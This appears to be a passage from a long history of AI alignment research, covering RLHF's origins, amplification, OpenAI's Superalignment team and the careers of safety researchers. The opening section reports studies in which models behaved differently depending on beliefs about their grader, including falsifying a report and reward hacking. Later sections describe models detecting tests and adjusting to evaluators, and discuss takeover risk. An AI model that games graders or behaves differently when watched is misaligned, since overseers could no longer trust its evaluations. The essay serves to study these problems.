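Beliefs about the grader therefore changed the early snapshot's result by 16 percentage points and the late snapshot's by 78. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it might have looked like an improvement on an ordinary honesty test. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

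Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from newer models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This second result is directly relevant to Turner's objection because it shows that a trained network represented its grader and used that representation to earn reward.

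These results make the old theory of wireheading more relevant to current systems than it seemed in 2022, but they don't justify its original certainty. The early o3 snapshot responded only weakly to its beliefs about the grader, much as Turner would expect. The rise during training was clear on two of the four main sets of programming tasks and uncertain on the other two. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives the models it releases.

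Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to respond to the grader's supposed preference. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version that others had trained to hack its rewards. On one choice of coding style, the supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the reward-hacking version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

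The method can't show why a model follows its grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid the changes that a low score would bring, as in the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and his co-authors described in 2019.

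## Learning from human preferences: where the routes met

In his work on corrupted reward, Everitt concluded that an agent needs information besides the reward it observes. In a June 2017 paper, six researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that people could supply this information with little effort by watching pairs of short clips and saying which was better. One neural network learned to predict their answers, and a second learned to behave in ways the first would score highly. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn its language models into commercial assistants. The paper brought together Paul Christiano, who had been going to MIRI's workshops since 2012, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who had both written their theses under Hutter.

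### Christiano's path to OpenAI

Christiano came to AI safety from theoretical computer science, where as an undergraduate he practised by trying to prove very small theorems. He approached alignment the same way, posting small contributions online. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he recalled that little mentorship was available at the time. One early post was a side observation from computer science that he thought might amuse LessWrong's readers. He isn't proud of it and doubts it did much to put him in touch with people.

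He belongs to the MIRI route because of the workshops he attended. Filan also lists him as a research associate at FHI but gives no starting date, so he may have become one after he joined OpenAI. His doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from a given amount of data. He finished it in 2017, the year of the preferences paper, which fits the suggestion that he at first worked at OpenAI while still studying.

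During his doctorate Christiano wrote a series of essays about agents that have no goal of their own. An approval-directed agent chooses its action like this:

action = argmax(a) E[rating the overseer would give a after thinking about it at length]

Such an agent will leave its off-switch alone if it predicts that the overseer would give a low rating to disabling it, so the designer doesn't need a separate correction for shutdown, such as Armstrong's utility indifference. But the overseer must be able to recognise a bad action, which is difficult when the agent knows more than the overseer. Christiano proposed amplification, in which copies of the agent help the overseer judge.

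In 2021 Christiano said that the essay on approval-directed agents was probably his favourite blog post, though he had not understood where the difficulties were when he wrote it. He also said that researchers might as well ask people "Is this good?" instead of inferring their wishes from their behaviour by elaborate methods. In the 2017 experiments, people answered the easier question of which of two things is better.

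### A reward model trained on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person prefers one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared.
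3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions go back to the agent.

The reward model gives a number to each step the agent takes. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for the two clips. The model's probability that the person will prefer the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, P is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to lower a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's answer. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

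The formula comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and it resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. A gap of 2.3 between R₁ and R₂ means odds of 10 to 1, as does a gap of 400 Elo points. Since people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps any predicted probability at 95%.

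The predictions depend only on the difference between the totals. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would leave them all unchanged, so the model learns which behaviour is better but not whether any of it is good enough. The researchers chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing behaviours than when scoring them. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores.

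To save human time, they trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to guess which answers would be most informative, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What the agents learned

The researchers first chose tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They then tried behaviours for which nobody had written a reward.

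| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most; stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot does backflips | 900 | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| A two-legged robot runs on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| A car keeps level with others in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stays level much of the time; changes of scenery confuse it |

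Contractors did most of the judging on the first two rows. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds to judge each pair, so each task needed half an hour to five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For one Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and labour $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback had therefore become cheap enough that reducing it further would save little.

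Sometimes human judgment worked better than the real reward. In Enduro the score rises when the player passes another car, which an agent acting at random seldom does. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, so the agent could start learning before it had passed a car.

These results show that the method can work, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it works. Each result with real human feedback came from a single training run, while the other curves averaged three or five runs. For the backflip and the other two new behaviours, the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

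### When the feedback stops

Leike described the main failure to Wiblin and Harris in 2018. Once people stop giving feedback, the agent keeps learning and reaches situations that the reward model wasn't trained on. The model's predictions there are little better than guesses, but a neural network keeps assigning rewards with the same confidence. The agent may then learn something bizarre that happens to score well.

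Goodhart's law also applied to the reward model. In Pong, some agents trained only on comparisons collected at the start of the run learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They kept returning the ball in the same pattern, in extremely long rallies.

A follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined comparisons with recordings of people playing. The researchers also froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed. The frozen model had been good enough to train the first agent, so a reward model that works for one agent may not be safe for another to optimise.

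Continued feedback lets people correct such tricks if they notice them. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 paper described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons by people who were fooled would have rewarded the trick.

### What was new, and who supplied it

In his written introduction to *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) calls his guest the inventor of RLHF, but in the interview he says that Christiano helped to invent it. The 2017 paper supports the second description. Its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, in which an agent learned a reward from people's comparisons and then optimised it. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had used comparisons of short clips in 2012, though a program simulated the human answers.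 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's system TAMER had learned a reward function from a real person's feedback on simpler tasks.

These projects used small problems, and several relied on features the researchers had coded by hand. The new paper made the approach work with deep neural networks, on robots with dozens of moving parts and on games. One change was that people compared short clips instead of the whole runs Akrour's group had shown. This took about 100 times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

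The method doesn't depend on AIXI or on MIRI's logic. The technique already existed, and the four routes seem to have supplied a reason to scale it up and some of the people who did so. Christiano had argued for years that an agent should take its guidance from an overseer's judgment, and the reward model is a practical, though inexact, version of that idea. An approval-directed agent rates each action separately, while the 2017 agents maximised total predicted reward. An agent that maximises total reward may still do something people dislike now if it expects more reward later.

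Leike brought a theorist's knowledge of reinforcement learning. His earlier paper on an agent that incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward also dealt with the cost of human feedback. But the 2017 paper cites it only when describing a better way of choosing questions, which the researchers left for later. Legg had co-founded DeepMind, which made Atari games a standard test for reinforcement learning agents. Dario Amodei brought experience of deep learning and had recently led the survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other two authors, Miljan Martic of DeepMind and Tom Brown, are not known to have come through any of the four routes. Brown later co-founded Anthropic.

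Christiano and colleagues also thank Evans, Victoria Krakovna and Laurent Orseau for reading drafts. Evans came from FHI and Krakovna from the LessWrong meetups, so people from all four routes had some part in the paper, though reading a draft may be a very small contribution. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the project had started the two labs' collaboration on technical safety, and that he hoped the labs would work more closely together.

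### Judging work that is too hard for one person

Anyone can recognise a backflip, but few people can judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network. In autumn 2018 researchers at both labs published plans for using AI to help people make such judgments.

OpenAI's plan was iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a person can answer hard questions by passing parts of them to copies of the agent being trained. Shlegeris, a fellow student of Leike's, worked on amplification at OpenAI.

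*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues including Everitt and Legg, set out DeepMind's plan, recursive reward modelling. The plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

The two methods would differ, for example, in how they identify the biggest risks in a hundred-page engineering design that is too long and technical for one person to take in.

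With amplification, the person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which components are new and what happens if the cooling fails. Each may need only a few facts from the document. Copies of the agent answer these smaller questions, and the person combines the answers. The agent then trains to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful the next time. At first the copies answer at random, and the person can handle only simple questions. Once the agent learns to answer those, the person can handle slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats.

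With recursive reward modelling, a new agent writes a complete report on the risks. Agents trained in earlier rounds on narrower jobs summarise chapters, check calculations and look for hazards the report has missed. The person uses their findings to compare two reports, and the comparisons train a reward model for the report-writing agent.

| | Amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
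| What the person does | Splits the question and combines the answers | Judges a finished report |
| What the helpers do | Answer parts of the question | Check parts of the report |
| What the new agent learns from | The combined answer, which it copies | The reward model's score |
| How it could fail | The question doesn't split into manageable parts | The report looks better than it is |

The two plans overlapped. Leike and colleagues described their plan as an instance of amplification that used a reward model instead of imitation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected that many important uses of amplification would also involve learning a reward function and maximising it.

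The main advantage of training on a reward is that the agent may find a solution no person would have thought of, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did with a move in 2016. The same freedom lets the agent find loopholes in the reward, and Leike and colleagues thought this problem, known as reward gaming, might be the greatest weakness of their approach.

They supported the assumption about judging with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy is less convincing when the agent may be trying to hide something. For example, a programmer can insert a security hole into a large program in a minute, but a reviewer may need weeks to find it.

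Leike and colleagues also left open whether mistakes build up from one generation of helpers to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation adds a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the judging. If nothing removes the flaws, the chance of at least one after ten generations is 40%. If each generation instead removes half the risk it inherits, the risk never exceeds 10%. The plan therefore depends on whether helpers can catch the mistakes of the system that trained them.

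The first tests of amplification used five kinds of puzzle. In one, the agent had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. This question can be split in two, because 64 shuffles are 32 shuffles followed by 32 more. The agents weren't given the correct answers, but they learned almost as fast as agents that were. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that, because a hand-written program did the splitting, the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

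### From Atari to GPT-3

Leike worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling at DeepMind for four years, then moved to OpenAI in early 2021, at about the time Christiano was leaving. Christiano said he mainly wanted to return to theory and would probably have gone sooner if another departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked with had also left, which gave him less reason to stay.

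Christiano had stayed at OpenAI so long largely to help build a team that would apply the best available methods to the newest models. He thought alignment might fail because developers did a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not very hard. The team continued under Leike, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that at first focused on theory.

The team's best-known result was InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained it with the help of 40 contractors. The model first learned to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and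 the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts without human-written answers.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where every fact should have come from the prompt, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Tests for social bias showed no significant improvement.

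Most of the ranked answers came from the imitation stage, so much of this feedback had stopped early, in the terms of the 2017 paper. The researchers therefore penalised the model for moving too far from its imitation-trained version. The penalty works a little like the base distribution in Taylor's quantilisers. It limits how hard the model can optimise a faulty score, but it does not give the quantiliser's guarantee.

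Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Four of the 20 authors (Christiano, Leike, Long Ouyang and Jacob Hilton) had attended MIRI workshops years before. Most of the others have no known connection to the four routes, and people who ran the company's products also worked on the paper.

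### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out in November 2022 and soon had 100 million users. If RLHF had made this possible, people who worked on it for safety reasons might have hastened the dangers they wanted to prevent. In January, Christiano (2023) replied to this charge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system could turn on its overseers before they could correct it. He thought researchers could study these problems better once the basic method worked. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF helped with alignment.

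Christiano thought that RLHF was not yet important to profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that other people would have developed it anyway by the time it became important.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the first claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and gave RLHF most of the credit. The figure is rough, and RLHF's contribution is hard to separate from those of a better underlying model and a free, simple chat page. But the InstructGPT results also count against Christiano's claim. The contractors preferred the final model to one trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, a large difference, though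 they were judging answers and not deciding what to pay for.

His second claim is stronger. According to another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, ChatGPT came from a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and he would probably have found this method or one just as good. The earlier work by Akrour and others also supports the claim, since the basic idea was available to anyone.

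In 2021, however, Christiano named two candidates for the work he was proudest of, and one was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. If that enthusiasm mattered, OpenAI probably had the method sooner than it otherwise would have. Both claims can be true if he brought the method forward by a year or two. Whether that did harm depends on what safety researchers learned in the extra time and how much a later start would have slowed the race that followed ChatGPT.

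In the 2021 session, before ChatGPT existed, someone asked Christiano how his research might turn out to have been bad for the world. He listed five ways, roughly from most to least plausible. The last was that alignment techniques might hasten dangerous AI, either because developers needed them to build powerful systems or because the techniques let developers profit from those systems. He thought he was more likely to crowd out better researchers or persuade people of something false.

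### The plan to automate alignment research

Leike did not expect RLHF to be enough for much more capable systems. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by him and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

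Leike explained his team's plan to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. RLHF depends on people understanding in detail what a system is doing, which they won't if it does the work of millions of researchers. The team would therefore build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, make sure they could trust it, and ask it to solve the harder problem of aligning more capable systems. They would check its work using earlier ideas, including amplification and recursive reward modelling. If it did 99% of the tasks, each human researcher could get about 100 times as much done.

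Filan objected that a system able to do this research would have to be clever, creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong, which is a dangerous combination. Filan also found it unclear what problems would be left for such a system to solve if people could already align it.

Leike replied that the system could do useful small tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, without pursuing any long-term goal. It would not need to be as capable as possible, because it would not have to compete with commercial products. His team could also measure whether a model was better at research or at dangerous things such as lying consistently or copying itself off the company's computers. Superintelligence would raise further problems, he said, and each generation of automated researchers would help to align the next.

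Leike accepted that the same system could also speed up work on making AI more capable, but he thought alignment would gain more because far fewer people worked on it. This is right if both fields get the same number of automated researchers, but not if companies divide computing power between the two fields as they now divide their staff.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Leike resigned and wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same research.

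In December 2025, Jan Leike's profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, listed him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Evan Hubinger the alignment science lead, so the two may share the job, or Leike's role may have changed. In September 2026, Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned over the risks AI companies were taking, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet.

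Christiano has also moved closer to the companies again. After founding ARC, he was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 he was head of ARC and sat on the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

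The Superalignment team's deadline was mid-2027. The first half of its plan, an AI system that can do research, now looks close. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research completely within 18 months. His own estimate is several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

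The second half, making sure the system is trustworthy, has gone much less well. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help with the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. This is still Leike's idea of handing the problem over to them, but with less time to check each generation before it trains the next.

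Checking AI systems has also become harder. Christiano said in a lecture that they can notice when people are testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This behaviour weakens one of the main safeguards in Leike's plan, which relied on tests to show whether an automated researcher would lie.

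In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He blamed it partly on training agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead them to seek power and hide what they have done, and he thought recent incidents showed that this was more than a theoretical worry. Two months later he told Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano now wants the companies to stop working on better algorithms immediately. He argues that they should not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because a company that had lost them could no longer slow things down by pausing.

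## How much the four routes explain

Leike and Christiano are the best-known people to have reached a lab's safety team by one of the four routes, but two careers don't show how much the routes mattered. A fairer test would include everyone known to have taken the routes, people with similar training who joined no lab, and safety leaders who had trained elsewhere.

### The people who took them

Documents show that sixteen people had been at one or more of the four places before they joined a lab's safety or policy research team between 2014 and 2021.

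| Person | Routes | Lab | Joined | Main idea carried there | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Hutter | DeepMind | Founder, 2010 | Intelligence as reward across many environments | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Jan Leike | Hutter, meetups, MIRI, FHI | DeepMind | 2016 | Learning rewards from people | Anthropic, December 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | MIRI | OpenAI | 2016, at first part-time | An overseer's approval as the agent's guide | ARC and the OpenAI Foundation, November 2026 |
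| Victoria Krakovna | Meetups, MIRI | DeepMind | 2016 or 2017 | Specification gaming | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
| Tom Everitt | Hutter, MIRI, FHI | DeepMind | By 2017 | Corrupted reward | Google DeepMind |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI | 2018 | Considering misuse before publishing | AVERI, early 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | OpenAI (intern) | 2019 | Mesa-optimisers | Anthropic, September 2026 |
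| Ramana Kumar | MIRI | DeepMind | By 2020 | None clear | Not known |
| Vladimir Mikulik | MIRI, FHI | DeepMind | By 2020 | Mesa-optimisers | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Girish Sastry | FHI | OpenAI | By 2020 | Human oversight of training | Independent researcher |
| Jacob Hilton | MIRI | OpenAI | By 2021 | None clear | Not known |
| Long Ouyang | MIRI | OpenAI | By 2021 | None clear | Not known |
| Nisan Stiennon | MIRI | OpenAI | By 2021 | None clear | Not known |
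| Allan Dafoe | FHI | DeepMind | 2021 | Limiting races between developers | Google DeepMind, autumn 2025 |
| Jade Leung | FHI | OpenAI | About 2021 | Sharing windfall profits | UK AI Security Institute, November 2025 |
| William Saunders | FHI | OpenAI | 2021 | Human oversight of training | Anthropic, autumn 2025 |

Legg founded his company before the period began, but he is in the table because the earliest evidence of a safety group at the company dates from 2016.

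Five more people probably qualify. Evans mentored Richard Ngo and Zac Kenton, though they may not have worked at FHI. Cullen O'Keefe wrote about the windfall clause with FHI's governance researchers before he joined OpenAI. János Kramár went from MIRI's workshops to DeepMind, but he may not have joined its safety team right away. Buck Shlegeris worked at OpenAI, but the main evidence that he studied in Canberra is an acknowledgement in Leike's thesis. Laurent Orseau doesn't quite qualify, because he was never Hutter's student.

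Ten of the sixteen researchers had been to MIRI or its events, eight had been to FHI, three had worked with Hutter and two had gone to LessWrong meetups. Only four (Leike, Everitt, Krakovna and Mikulik) had more than one route. They make up a quarter of the table, or about a fifth if the five probable cases are included and each had one route. The only evidence for Everitt's link to FHI is a photograph.

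The numbers are so small that one new document could change the ranking. MIRI published the names of people at its workshops, whereas the meetup notices list only a few speakers. MIRI's lead over the meetups may therefore be mostly due to its more complete records.

The table also doesn't distinguish brief contact from long contact. Kumar, Hilton and Ouyang are included because they attended a MIRI workshop lasting a few days, while Dafoe spent about four years building a research group at FHI. Kumar later worked on reward tampering, and Hilton, Ouyang and Stiennon worked on human feedback. Neither subject requires the mathematical logic that MIRI's workshops mostly covered.

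Nobody knows how many people worked on the labs' safety teams by 2021, so the share made up by the sixteen can't be calculated. Paper authorship is a rough substitute. The 2017 preferences paper has six authors, three of whom are in the table. The gridworlds paper has eight, including four from the table, and the 2022 InstructGPT paper has twenty, also including four. The routes may have mattered less as the labs grew, although the InstructGPT paper also lists people who worked on products.

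### Similar training, different careers

Daniel Filan had almost the same connections as Leike, through Hutter's group, the Canberra meetups and MIRIx. But he went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, and did not join an AI lab during this period.

He had stayed in touch with the others. CHAI (2018) reports that he met MIRI researchers at a joint event that April and spent two and a half weeks at the summer fellows programme, which Hubinger also attended that year. In August he taught about 30 students how an agent can infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

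Filan had contact with three of the four places but did not join a lab, so that much contact was not enough to bring someone to one. Timing may explain part of the difference between Filan and Leike. Leike finished his doctorate in 2016, just as DeepMind was building its safety group, while Filan was still at Berkeley in 2018.

Michael Cohen is a similar case. He wrote about AIXI-like agents with Hutter, then worked at FHI, and stayed in university research. Shlegeris fits this group less well because he worked at OpenAI for a time, but he did not settle at a lab and joined MIRI in 2018. Armstrong, Evans and Ryan Carey, all from FHI, also stayed outside the labs.

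Some other people who led safety work at the labs had no documented time at the four places. Dario Amodei trained speech recognition systems before he worked on safety. Chris Olah studied ways to visualise what neural networks learn. John Schulman developed reinforcement learning algorithms and helped found OpenAI. He took over its alignment research for a few months after Leike left in 2024. Geoffrey Irving came from Google Brain and led safety research at OpenAI and then DeepMind.

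Rohin Shah earned his doctorate at CHAI, where he worked on systems that help a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. By November 2021 he was on DeepMind's technical safety team, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021).

These five careers are good evidence that people could lead safety work at a lab without passing through one of the four places, though the places may still have influenced them. In the same interview, Shah said he had spent much of the past year on inner alignment, the kind of problem that the CoinRun agents had exhibited. He thought the paper on mesa-optimisers had made the problem prominent in 2019, though he was "not a huge fan" of its framing.

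CHAI had links to the other institutions. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013. One could reasonably count CHAI as a fifth route, which would move Shah from the comparison group into the table. The result depends partly on which institutions count as routes.

### Where the "concrete problems" came from

Ideas can also spread without people changing jobs, so it helps to trace what the labs' researchers read. The best document for this is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey led by Amodei and Olah, with Schulman and Christiano among their co-authors. Amodei later ran safety research at OpenAI.

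In June 2016 Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that researchers should ground their concerns in real machine learning. The survey describes five ways in which an office-cleaning robot could go wrong:

- It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (side effects).
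- It shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It can't ask about every object, so it may treat a lost phone like a sweet wrapper (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The citations for each problem give a rough idea of where it came from. The last column counts works with at least one author who had a known tie to any of the four places, plus Ring and Orseau's delusion box paper, which used Hutter's theory.

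| Problem | Works cited in its section | Tied to the four places |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 12 | 2 |
| Reward hacking | 26 | At least 6 |
| Scalable oversight | 11 | 1 |
| Safe exploration | 17 | None known |
| Distributional shift | 63 | None known |

For side effects, Amodei and colleagues credit Armstrong with an earlier, informal version of the problem, in a 2012 post about agents with a low impact. Most of the possible remedies came from elsewhere. One was to penalise an agent's empowerment, a quantity from information theory:

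empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the agent's future actions and its future state

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with the key has more. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can press it or not. An agent might also smash a vase now to lose the option of breaking it later. The survey presents empowerment as a sign that simple measures can capture something about influence, not as a solution.

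The section on reward hacking draws the most on work from the four places. It cites Ring and Orseau, two papers from Hutter's group and two by Daniel Dewey of FHI. It also draws on the work of engineers who had encountered the problem without any theory of ideal agents. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Advertising systems had a related fault. If a program shows popular adverts in larger type, more people click on them, and a short burst of popularity can become permanent.

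Amodei and colleagues argued that these cases, which engineers could have treated as separate mistakes, had general causes, such as a robot's limited view of the mess it is supposed to clear. Hutter's circle saw the problem in a similar way. The survey also called for more realistic versions of the delusion box, and 17 months later DeepMind's tomato gridworld included one.

The section on scalable oversight cites only one work from the four routes, but according to a footnote, the main proposal "draws heavily" on an essay by Christiano. He suggested that an agent should see its reward in only a small share of its attempts, perhaps 10%, while the designers judge it on all of them. The agent would have to learn which easily obtained signals predict the real reward. For example, asking "is the room clean?" may be a good stand-in for a detailed inspection. Hiding the mess under a rug would make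 this signal less reliable, so the agent would have a reason not to. The preferences paper a year later put a similar idea into practice.

Safe exploration and distributional shift came from established research. The survey calls safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five, and people who flew robot helicopters had long cared about it. For distributional shift, the survey draws on statistics and econometrics, and on its authors' own experience with speech recognition. A system trained on clear recordings did badly on noisy ones, but was often very confident in its wrong answers.

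The raw counts exaggerate the difference. Amodei and colleagues deliberately reviewed more literature for the two learning problems, because more of it existed. They were also writing for machine learning researchers who distrusted talk of superintelligence, so they had a reason to cite work those readers respected. They described MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own, and noted that neither MIRI nor FHI had worked much on modern machine learning.

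The survey also includes ideas from the four places without citing a source where they appear. One suggested defence, "variable indifference", has an agent maximise its reward without trying to change how the reward works. This closely resembles Armstrong's utility indifference, but the survey cites his report only in a later section. The survey's "trip wires", tempting loopholes that reveal a cheating agent, had appeared in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

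The acknowledgements show more personal contact than the citations do. Legg, Orseau, Krakovna and David Krueger gave detailed feedback, and Dewey, Jessica Taylor and Toby Ord of FHI took part in discussions. The acknowledgements also help explain how Christiano could be at Berkeley and OpenAI in the same month, since he did less than half of his work on the survey at OpenAI and as a contractor.

On this evidence, early descriptions of side effects and reward hacking came from the four places, and much of scalable oversight came from Christiano. The other two problems, and most of the methods for all five, came from mainstream research.

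### Anthropic's founders and first staff

None of Anthropic's founders is among the sixteen, though the company should be the best case for the four routes, since they started it as a safety company. Lists of the founders usually include seven people who had worked at OpenAI: Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Olah. Some lists add Benjamin Mann.

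Several of Anthropic's founders had contact with researchers from these groups. Amodei and Clark had worked with FHI on the malicious use report, but both were already at OpenAI. The acknowledgements of the 2016 survey include Kaplan, a physicist. Amodei had also worked closely with Christiano, Leike and Legg on human preferences, so he knew the ideas well by the time he co-founded Anthropic and had learned at least some of them through colleagues.

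Likewise, nobody in the table co-wrote Anthropic's first alignment paper, published in December 2021. This is an imperfect check on the first staff, because some of them may not be listed as authors, and some authors may have gone to meetups that left no record. Still, nobody in the table joined Anthropic as their first lab. Hubinger, Leike, Mikulik and Saunders all arrived in 2023 or later, after working at another lab.

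Anthropic's early links to the safety movement were partly financial. Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor, led its first funding round in 2021. The headline of *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) refers to the safety movement "that helped create it". That fairly describes the company's money and ideas, but its founders had mostly trained outside the four places, in machine learning, physics and other fields.

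### Money, skills and friends

Philanthropy may explain some of the four places' apparent influence. The Future of Life Institute's grants supported Christiano while he worked on the 2016 survey, and later helped pay for Saunders and Sastry's Atari experiments. Open Philanthropy became FHI's largest funder. Without this money, several people in the table might have had no safety research to do.

But at least seven of the sixteen (Legg, Leike, Krakovna, Christiano, Kumar, Hilton and Stiennon) had been in contact with one of the places before the institute announced its first grants in July 2015. Large grants can't have caused their first interest, although smaller gifts already kept MIRI running. Money is a better explanation for the five people whose only route was FHI, since FHI's income had started to grow by the time Saunders, Sastry, Dafoe and Leung appeared there.

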